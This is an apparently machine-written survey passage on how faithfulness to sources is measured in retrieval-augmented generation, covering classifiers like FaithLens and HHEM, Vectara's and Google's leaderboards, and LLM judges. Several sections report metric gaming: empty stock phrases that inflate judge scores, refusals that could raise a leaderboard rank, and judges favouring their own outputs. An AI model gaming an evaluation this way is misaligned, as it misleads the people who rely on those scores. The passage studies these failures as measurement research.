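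Ordinary sources also contain fewer clear contradictions than these tests do. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs of a fact-checked claim and a piece of evidence, mostly from web searches. About half of the evidence took no clear position or was insufficient to judge the claim. In CounterFact, a popular artificial dataset, 97% of the passages that supported a claim contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory. Such conflicts were much rarer in the real evidence, and so were cases in which evidence made a model less likely to give the answer that the evidence supported. *CUB* (2025) finds that many techniques for improving a model's use of its sources score better on simple artificial data than on natural examples.

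Replacement tests are still the clearest way to show that a source can determine an answer, but they can't establish how often it does so in normal use.

### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look inside the model for signs that it used the evidence. The easiest signs to read are attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up these weights for each source sentence as a baseline to compare with ContextCite. But a model can draw on a passage without the passage changing its answer, so attention weights alone are weak evidence that the answer depends on the passage.

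In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) use a second network to represent the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They select the features that best predict human labels of hallucination and train a simple detector on them. On RAGTruth text generated by Llama 2 7B, the detector had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method that used internal signals.

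However, the labels record only whether the source supports an answer, so a supported answer gets the same label whether it came from memory or from the passage. Training therefore doesn't teach the detector to distinguish the two. Xiong and colleagues also altered passages and found that the features responded. This shows that the source affects the features, but not that the features affect the answer.

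Attribution graphs come closer to tracing influence. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) work backwards from each output token through the model's layers, dividing credit for it among the earlier tokens. They then group tokens into fragments and link each fragment of the response to the fragments that contributed most to it. Hallucinated fragments tend to depend on the model's earlier text rather than on the source.

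This is a plausible account of how a model drifts away from its source, but the way credit is assigned depends on the rules chosen for dividing it. The final verdict also comes from a classifier that reads the linked fragments as text and had already learned to compare texts, so some of its accuracy may come from checking whether one text supports another rather than from the graph. Blocking the paths that the graph identifies and seeing whether the answer changes would give stronger evidence that the model used the source.

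### Should a model follow a source that seems false?

When the data date the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, a model can respond in three ways:

- It can obey silently and write that the battle took place in 2013.
- It can override the data silently and write 1620.
- It can flag the conflict: "The data give 2013, but the battle took place in 1620."

The case for following a source that contradicts the model's memory is that people supply sources because the model's knowledge is incomplete or out of date. A model that rejected every such source would reject real news. The user may also be writing fiction or want to know what a flawed document contains. If the output repeats an error in the source, someone can at least trace it.

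The argument against repeating a false source without comment is that readers act on what they are told. Wu and colleagues argue that models should not blindly repeat a document, and mention a Google AI summary that recommended putting glue on pizza, presumably because of a bad web page. Luo and colleagues built a more dangerous example. A patient with a stab wound to the chest needs blood drained from around the heart, but a fabricated article recommends draining the space around the lungs. The user asks the model to add the article's advice to an emergency department's protocol. If the model has learned the correct treatment but adds the advice without comment, it leaves out the warning the user most needs.

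Silent overriding avoids that harm when the model is right. But the reader will assume that the new statement came from the source, so the error in the source stays hidden. If the model is wrong, it replaces a correct fact with a false one without indicating the change. For a task meant to rely on a source, silent overriding seems the worst of the three.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, proposed that models should identify a conflict and point to the passage responsible. However, Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct, and users who see many false warnings will probably stop reading them. Some outputs, such as a caption or a database field, also have no room for a comment. Still, if a model flags a conflict by mistake, the reader can see the source's version and check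 it, which isn't possible if the model mistakenly replaces that version with its own. Flagging therefore seems the best default when the disagreement matters. Following the document without comment is fine for fiction, or when the user only wants to know what the document contains.

Current models don't do this reliably. In realistic writing tasks, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. The five models they tested flagged the error in nearly every response to the least plausible documents, but in only about a quarter of responses to the most plausible. Some of this drop is to be expected because the same models rated the documents' plausibility, and a model that can't detect what is wrong with a document will both rate it highly and fail to flag it. Still, users are least likely to catch the errors in the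 most plausible documents.

Many tests can't distinguish a model that follows a false source from one that reports what the source says but flags it as wrong. Bang and colleagues count a response to FaithEval as correct if it contains the expected answer. A test scored this way would accept both "2013" and "2013 according to the data, but really 1620".

The distinction matters for rebuttals because a search for evidence about a false claim often returns pages that repeat it. A model that silently followed such a page would endorse the claim. If it silently overrode the page instead, it might write a correct rebuttal but cite a page that supports the false claim.

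## Trained classifiers as judges

MiniCheck, a trained classifier, did better than removal scores in most of Bouke's tests. Such classifiers require little enough compute to check every output of a system, and at least one company uses one to rank language models. The reliability of the results depends on how a classifier combines many small comparisons into one verdict and how often it gets those comparisons wrong.

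### From sentence pairs to a verdict

Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of short texts, such as captions, so they do poorly when the premise is a whole article. SummaC, from Laban and colleagues, gets around this in a few steps that many later classifiers share in some form:

1. Split the source into sentences or longer chunks, and the output into sentences or claims.
2. For every chunk and claim, calculate the probability that the chunk entails the claim.
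3. Keep the highest probability for each claim.
4. Combine the claims' scores, usually by taking their average or the lowest one.
5. Compare the result with a threshold, often 0.5.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-sentence subscription policy as an example: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension, (2) only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity, (3) the trial lasts 14 days, and (4) users who qualify may request one seven-day extension. Here are three claims from an answer about this policy, with invented probabilities of entailment.

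| Claim | (1) | (2) | (3) | (4) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial lasts 14 days. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by 7 days. | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The trial includes priority email support. | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The second claim follows from the policy only when sentences 1, 2 and 4 are combined, so no single pair scores high and the classifier wrongly rejects the claim. Longer chunks reduce this problem. Yu and colleagues' own system asks a prompted language model about overlapping chunks, then has it check each claim against the full source. About 77% of the answers the system flagged contained an error when chunks were 25 sentences long, compared with 64% to 68% when they were 15.

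Keeping the highest score also lets some unsupported claims pass, because a longer source gives them more chances to score above the threshold by accident. If each irrelevant chunk has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, an unsupported claim checked against 50 chunks passes with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Taking the highest score also ignores contradictions elsewhere in the source. When an article quotes a false claim to debunk it, the chunk with the quotation may appear to entail the claim, and the chunk that refutes it can't lower the maximum. Yu and colleagues use the opposite rule, so that one contradiction outweighs any amount of support. This protects against the quotation problem, but it also means that a single chunk that seems to contradict the claim when read out of context can outweigh all the support, which is one reason they check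 against the full source afterwards.

### From SummaC to FaithLens

SummaC reuses existing entailment models. One version, SummaC-Conv, also learns how to weigh all of a claim's scores instead of keeping only the highest. Later developers mostly changed the training data. Zha and colleagues trained AlignScore (2023) on examples from seven established tasks, recast as the single task of deciding whether one text supports another. MiniCheck uses far fewer training examples, which language models wrote for the purpose.

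Si and colleagues compared several classifiers on 12 datasets that Seo and colleagues had cleaned by removing ambiguous claims and wrong labels. The scores are averages of macro F1.

| Judge | Parameters | Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | not public | not public | 86.1 |

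FaithLens, their own classifier, starts from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 56.3 without further training. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a label for each training example. Si and colleagues kept an example only if it passed three tests:

- The label matched the one in the original dataset.
- The explanation made Llama more confident of the correct label.
- Showing the example to Llama made it more confident of the correct labels on at least half of a varied set of other examples.

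Training on all 52,000 examples without these tests lowered the final average to 81.2, so discarding nearly half the data helped.

They then trained FaithLens with reinforcement learning, giving it one point for the right label, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained copy of Llama to the right label. The last reward is meant to make explanations informative. But an explanation that only stated the verdict might also lead Llama to the same label, and it would earn the point whenever the verdict was right. Removing this reward lowered the classifier's average slightly, from 86.4 to 85.7, and GPT-4.1's ratings of the explanations more, from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100. In a comparison of 120 explanations, human judges found FaithLens's more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

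FaithLens's average lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and it comes mainly from two summarisation datasets. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 datasets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens has a clearer advantage in cost, at about $0.10 to check 1,200 examples compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the result shows that a small classifier can match a much larger general model from late 2025 on this task.

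Splitting claims into smaller ones made almost no difference to any of these judges, probably because the items in these benchmarks are already short. The average for FaithLens rose only from 86.4 to 86.6. Yu and colleagues worked with whole answers and found a larger benefit. When they asked GPT-4o mini to mark unsupported passages directly, its marks overlapped very little with those made by people (an F1 score of 0.08). Their full system scored 0.40 with the same model.

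### One bad claim in ten

A classifier's verdicts on claims can produce very different headline figures, depending on what counts as one unit. If a share p of claims is unsupported and the errors are independent, the share of responses with n claims that contain at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, about 18% of 10-claim responses will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 20 claims per response, the figure rises to about 33%, so a model that writes longer answers looks worse by this measure even if its claims are just as reliable.

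Errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads the source's main point will probably make several wrong claims in one response and none in the next. If 2% of claims are wrong and each response contains ten claims, the share of responses with an error can range from 2%, when every error falls in a response that is wrong throughout, to 20%, when no response has more than one error. A claim-level rate therefore can't be converted into a response-level rate without knowing how the errors cluster.

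The judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, again independently, it will flag 40% of ten-claim responses that contain no error. Averaging the scores avoids this but hides real errors. Nine claims that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.05 average 0.86, well above the usual threshold. For a summary that someone will rely on as a whole, the strict rule seems right, but it requires a judge that rarely rejects supported claims.

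### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from retrieved documents, publishes a ranking of language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Each model summarises the same articles, with instructions to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's classifier, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), then scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and their share of the model's summaries is its published rate.

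When a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves the refusal out of the hallucination rate. A model could therefore improve its rank by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also reports an answer rate. The chart of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

Vectara replaced its dataset in late 2025 because the best models had bunched together at the top of the old ranking. The new dataset has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long. About half are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts, including a manual on how a chip's pin settings determine its start-up sequence.

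Rates rose sharply. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Both the articles and the prompt had changed, so the rise doesn't mean that models had become less faithful. Vectara had also changed the classifier earlier, and its *Hallucination Leaderboard* page from August 2025 lists the HHEM-1.0 and HHEM-2.1 rankings separately. Rates from different versions are not comparable.

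Longer and more complex articles had higher hallucination rates. Vectara attributes this to their difficulty for the models, but they may also be difficult for HHEM. A classifier that failed to find the supporting sentence in a long manual would report a hallucination where there was none, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two effects. Correct background information also counts against a model if it isn't in the article, so a model that has more knowledge and adds more of it may have a higher rate.

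Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to HHEM. The post that introduced the new leaderboard ends by offering potential customers the classifier and a tool that corrects hallucinations. This interest gives the company little reason to favour one model over another, but it benefits if people believe that hallucination is common and that HHEM can detect it. The articles are also private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's verdicts against the sources.

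*FaithBench*, a Vectara-led benchmark, shows Vectara's own HHEM doing only slightly better than chance on difficult summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), also from Vectara's researchers, cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for building FaithJudge, a prompted judge.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so it catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If p is the true share of unfaithful summaries, the share m that it flags is

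m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 17% |

The second model makes twice as many errors as the first, but its measured error rate is only about a quarter higher. For both models, most of the flagged summaries are faithful. The measured rates still rank the two models correctly, and always will if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and are the same for every model.

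Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (m + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model, this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.70 = 0.05, the true 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction becomes useless when the judge is close to guessing. The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a balanced accuracy of 55% gives a denominator of 0.10, which makes any error in m ten times as large in p. If the judge only guesses, the denominator is 0 and the verdicts carry no information about the true rate.

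The formula can also return impossible values. HHEM measured a rate of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the formula would give a true rate of about −10%. The assumed specificity must be wrong, because false alarms alone would have produced a measured rate near 10%. Unless most of that model's summaries were unfaithful, HHEM must have accepted well over 90% of the faithful ones.

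A less obvious failure occurs when the judge's accuracy differs between models. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 10%, but the second copies more of the source's wording, and the judge's specificity for its summaries is 0.95 instead of 0.90. The measured rates are 17% and 12.5%. Using 0.90 for both, the correction gives 10% for the first model and about 3.6% for the second, which widens the measured gap even though the true rates are equal. Avoiding this requires human labels for a random sample of each model's outputs. Labels from a public benchmark aren't a substitute, because its texts may be much easier or harder than the ones under test.

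With 7,700 articles, chance variation in a rate near 10% is only about 0.7 percentage points either way. The judge's mistakes are a much greater source of uncertainty, and a larger dataset doesn't reduce them.

### Hard summaries and missed errors

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on summaries that ten language models had written for Vectara's original leaderboard. They ran five detectors on the summaries and chose source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing noisy passages left 660 summaries of 66 passages.

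Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages with one of three labels. "Unwanted" covers contradictions and false additions, "benign" covers additions a reader would accept, and "questionable" covers cases people might disagree on. A summary with no marked passages is "consistent". Two or three people labelled each summary and then discussed their differences. In some batches, their agreement before the discussion was no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement after discussion reached 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, but only 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate category.

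The ranking of models depends on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of these summaries, which put it fourth. When questionable and benign hallucinations were also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it dropped to joint seventh.

No detector did well on FaithBench. GPT-4 Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. HHEM-2.1 reached 55.7%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announcement describes the classifier as better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations. HHEM-2.1 also outscored both models on FaithBench, but this is weak evidence of its quality because GPT-4 scored only 53.5%.

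These scores are low partly because of how Bao and colleagues picked the summaries. When five detectors split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary can only be 40% or 60%. MiniCheck wasn't one of the five and did no better, which suggests that the summaries were also inherently hard. The scores come from testing 2024 detectors on deliberately difficult cases, so they don't measure accuracy on ordinary text.

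Yu and colleagues provide newer evidence from a less selective dataset, RAGTruth++. Its annotators re-examined 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth and marked 865 hallucinated passages, compared with 86 in the original labels. In the table below, recall is the share of faulty responses that a detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are faulty.

| Detector | Type | Recall | Precision |
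|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | Trained classifier | 0.269 | 1.000 |
| LettuceDetect | Trained classifier that marks words | 0.233 | 0.921 |
| RT4CHART | Prompted GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 0.718 | 0.845 |

The two trained classifiers were nearly always right when they flagged something, but they missed about three quarters of the faulty responses. Yu and colleagues gave HHEM each response as a whole, so one bad claim could be missed among many good ones. That can't fully explain the misses, since LettuceDetect examines individual words and missed even more. The tenfold increase in marked passages may reflect a stricter standard as well as errors the first annotators overlooked.

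On a second relabelled dataset, which covers the whole RAGTruth test set, HHEM's recall was 0.608 and RT4CHART's was 0.920. Yu and colleagues produced those labels themselves, and rechecked only responses where a language model disagreed with the original label. This probably favours their system, which also relies on a language model, so RAGTruth++ is the fairer test.

A detector's recall evidently depends heavily on the dataset. If HHEM had no false alarms, a measured hallucination rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 16% at a recall of 0.608 and about 37% at 0.269. These datasets don't show whether HHEM's recall on the summaries in Vectara's leaderboard is close to either figure.

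RT4CHART's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised its recall on RAGTruth++ from 0.718 to 0.983, which means it missed fewer than one in fifty faulty responses instead of more than a quarter. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as broadly stable under this change.

### Higher scores without better summaries

A judge can agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) checked six methods for this problem: SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, QuestEval, UniEval and a prompted language model, GPT-4o mini. QuestEval compares answers to questions about the source and the summary, and UniEval is a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality.

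A small neural network was trained to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as how many words the summary shares with the source. Summaries it labelled confidently and correctly were "easy", and those it labelled confidently but wrongly were "hard". Every method did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined steeply even on those of medium difficulty.

This suggests that the judges rely partly on surface features, although some decline was likely anyway. Word overlap is a sensible clue, and the hard group consists of the summaries for which such clues are misleading. The group will also include summaries that annotators mislabeled. If a summary copies its source almost word for word and an annotator marked it unfaithful by mistake, the network will confidently classify it as faithful, and so will a good judge.

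Their second test avoids most of these problems by changing the summary. They took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits, and had GPT-4 make other edits that should not change the facts, such as paraphrases. A good judge's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a paraphrase. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a sentence was reworded to express the same fact with a negation, such as when "mistakenly believed" a test was on one day became "did not realize" it was on another.

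Most of the methods also gave an unfaithful summary a higher score when Ramprasad and Wallace added random sentences from the source to it. The increase was often as large as for a real correction. Averaging explains at least part of this. If a summary's two sentences score 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.45 and the summary fails. Adding a copied sentence that scores 1.0 raises the average to 0.63, and the summary passes even though the error is still there. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would prevent this.

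It would not prevent the effect in their third test, where the added text had no content. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored the fragment alone over 0.2 points higher, on average, than the actual summaries. Adding a stock phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. These gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models.

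In one example, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about when the PlayStation 4 went on sale in Britain. Adding a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document raised the score to 0.76, above a threshold of 0.5. Adding a meaningless fragment raised MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49. Ramprasad and Wallace picked these two cases for their large effects. Using a score to rank or select outputs rewards people and models for finding such phrases, even if the classifiers never learned to handle them because no honest summary ends this way.

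The prompted GPT-4o mini was much more robust. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, changed its scores little after harmless edits, and was hardly affected by the empty phrases. Its weakness was a reliance on memorized facts. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used factual claims from Wikipedia, altered versions of those claims, and source documents rewritten to agree with the altered versions. The model then scored a supported and an unsupported summary against each document.

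| Source document | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.2% |
| Altered | False | True | 3.1% |

In the second row, the model should prefer the false summary because it agrees with the document. The model wrongly preferred the true but unsupported summary about fifteen times as often as it made the corresponding mistake with true documents. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed significantly. It still ranked the pair correctly or gave both the same score in about 97% of cases, so memory biased its judgements but usually didn't determine them.

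Ramprasad and Wallace advise caution with prompted judges when sources contain myths, misinformation or little-known facts. They did not run this test on the trained classifiers, so their results don't show that the classifiers are any safer. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version and FaithLens both started as general language models, and training them to compare texts would not have erased what they had already learned.

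## Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no training for its task, and researchers can change its standard by rewriting the prompt. But the judge Ramprasad and Wallace tested sometimes relied on memorised facts instead of the source, and other experiments show that this can be a serious problem.

### A judging prompt

A judging prompt usually contains the source, the response and instructions for comparing them. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) print several prompts they tried. In one, the judge labels each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (such as a greeting). The judge gives a short reason for each label and, for supported and contradictory sentences, quotes the relevant part of the source. The instructions call for strictness and include the line "You should not employ world knowledge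 unless it is truly trivial." In the prompt's example, the source says that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported.

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on about 400 responses that people had labelled. A response counts as grounded only if every claim that needs support has it. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

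| Prompt | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 95% | 4% |
| A label and an excerpt for each sentence | 56% | 5% |
| The same, followed by a second check | 37% | 21% |

When prompted for a single verdict, the judge passed almost everything. Having it label each sentence and find excerpts helped a great deal with little downside. The second check caught more errors but also rejected many good responses. Only about 60 of the responses were ungrounded, so the first column is approximate. A simple program can also confirm that the excerpts appear in the source, though not that they support the sentence.

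### FACTS Grounding

Jacovi and colleagues built these prompts for FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google with 1,719 requests, half of them private. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. The scoring has three steps:

1. The judges decide whether the response is eligible, meaning that it adequately addresses the request. "Wind energy is good because it's renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too" may be fully supported, but it is a poor summary of a detailed report.
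2. Each judge decides whether the whole response is grounded.
3. Each judge's score for a model is the share of responses that are both eligible and grounded. The model's final score is the average across judges.

Without the eligibility check, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. In the original version, a response was ineligible only if all three judges rejected it, and the check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

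The current version dates from December 2025. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the requests but replaced the judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested the new judges on 320 responses with human labels, and the precision and recall they report imply these counts:

| Judge | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses caught | Accuracy |
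|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% |
| A judge that passes everything | 252 of 252 | 0 of 68 | 78.8% |

Both judges are less accurate than one that passes everything, but they are more useful because they catch some errors. Cheng and colleagues chose them because they had higher macro F1 scores than the other combinations of model and prompt.

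Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding leaderboard at launch with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

These scores differ from the true share of grounded responses. If the judges made errors at the same rates as in the test, scores would range from about 42% for a model with no grounded responses to about 78% for a model with only grounded ones. o3 scored below this range. Ineligible responses may explain part of this, but the judges were probably also stricter with o3's responses than with those in the test. Their error rates therefore seem to vary between models, which makes the scores hard to correct.

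The scores are also a poor measure of whether a model used the source documents, because the judges check only whether the documents support the response. Jacovi and colleagues want models to avoid drawing on what they learned in training, but acknowledge that the documents came from the web and may be in the training data.

### FaithJudge

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. Vectara uses it to rank models on summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, and reports that the examples substantially improve the judge's detection of hallucinations.

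Examples can show a judge how annotators separate supported claims from unsupported ones, which is hard to explain in instructions. Seo and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o nine examples made it much less likely to accept claims that depend on outside knowledge. This finding doesn't establish whether examples also stop a judge from relying on its memory.

### When the reference contradicts the judge's memory

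Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this reliance with a very simple task. A judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the original answer to a question about the best goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon, and the replacement is Jens Lehmann. This gives four pairings:

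| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | Verdict from memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | correct | correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | incorrect | incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | correct | incorrect |
| Lehmann | Buffon | incorrect | correct |

A judge that ignored the reference and relied on accurate memory would get every verdict right with the original reference and every verdict wrong with the swapped one.

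Lee and colleagues ran thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four sets of questions: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ and FreshQA. For a "random" swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same dataset, which often made no sense as an answer to the question. For a "plausible" swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. These are some of the accuracies on SciQ, which has science questions:

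| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Original reference | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

The judges did worst on the third pairing, in which the candidate matches the swapped reference and the judge rejects it anyway. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every candidate, whether it conflicted with the reference or with the judge's own memory. Llama scored only 36.2%, so even if it rejected every candidate that matched the swapped reference, it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the original answers, which contradict that reference.

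Lee and colleagues write that all the judges show substantial drops in accuracy, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. The problem is not inevitable, though it was severe in many judges used in 2024 and 2025.

#### Is prior belief the cause?

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judge's belief, meaning the answer it gives without a reference. They offer three pieces of evidence:

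- They took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared.
- Swapping in a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, did more damage than swapping in an obscure one.
- On FreshQA, swaps did less damage when the facts in question change quickly, presumably because models hold weaker beliefs about them.

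The result with the judge's own answers is less conclusive than it looks. On those questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief and the new one agrees with it. If any conflict between reference and belief were enough to cause errors, accuracy should have risen after the swap, but it hardly changed. A likely explanation is that the judge's beliefs on these questions are weak and only strong beliefs override a reference. The results on fast-changing facts fit this explanation.

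Random swaps also confound the effect of a judge's beliefs with the effect of an absurd reference. If the reference answer to a question about goalkeepers is Elizabeth II, a judge may treat it as a mistake even without a firm belief about who the best goalkeeper is. Plausible swaps isolate the effect of a specific belief better. They lower GPT-4o's score by 8 to 22 points, depending on the dataset, which is still a large drop for a task that mostly involves comparing two names.

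#### Size, reasoning and prompts

Larger judges were not consistently better, and Qwen2.5 32B lost more accuracy than the 7B version. This makes sense if larger models store more facts and rely on them more heavily.

Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help much more. On SciQ with random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 14 points and the ordinary version lost 49. GPT-5 also reasons before answering. But prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the loss from plausible swaps on all four datasets and increased the loss from random swaps on three of them, including from 49 to 66 points on SciQ. Lee and colleagues found that written reasoning can make the judge rely more on its own beliefs when the conflict is large.

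Stronger instructions to follow the reference cut the SciQ loss from 49 to 34 points. Worked examples made no real difference on SciQ and slightly increased the loss from plausible swaps on every dataset. Examples like FaithJudge's may therefore improve the standard a judge applies without making it check the source more closely, although Lee and colleagues tested short reference answers, not documents.

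### Do judges favour their own outputs?

Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own models' responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. A model might also give its own responses high scores because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations by adding human scores. In simplified form, their model is

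judge's score = a + b × (human score) + g × (own output) + f × (same family)

where "own output" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "same family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. The number a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely its scores follow the human ones, g is self-preference, and f is preference for related models. In their illustration, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If people score two responses at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

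One study collected 5,364 responses from nine models to 596 prompts. Three people and all nine models rated the responses on six qualities, including faithfulness. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, two older Claude models showed almost no preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own responses too low. The main estimates of this bias combine all six qualities, so they may not hold for faithfulness alone.

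The method assumes that human scores capture quality accurately, but here they were noisy. Agreement among the three raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. With noisy scores, the regression corrects for only part of the real differences in quality, and the uncorrected part makes strong models appear to favour themselves and weak models appear to do the opposite. That matches the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so noise probably explains only part of the pattern.

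*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) reports a larger gap. The paper's system adds missing facts to a database by searching Wikipedia for evidence. When DeepSeek-V3 both ran the system and judged the results, it rated 33.7% of the added facts as supported by the passages. Qwen2.5 7B rated 14.1% of the same facts as supported.

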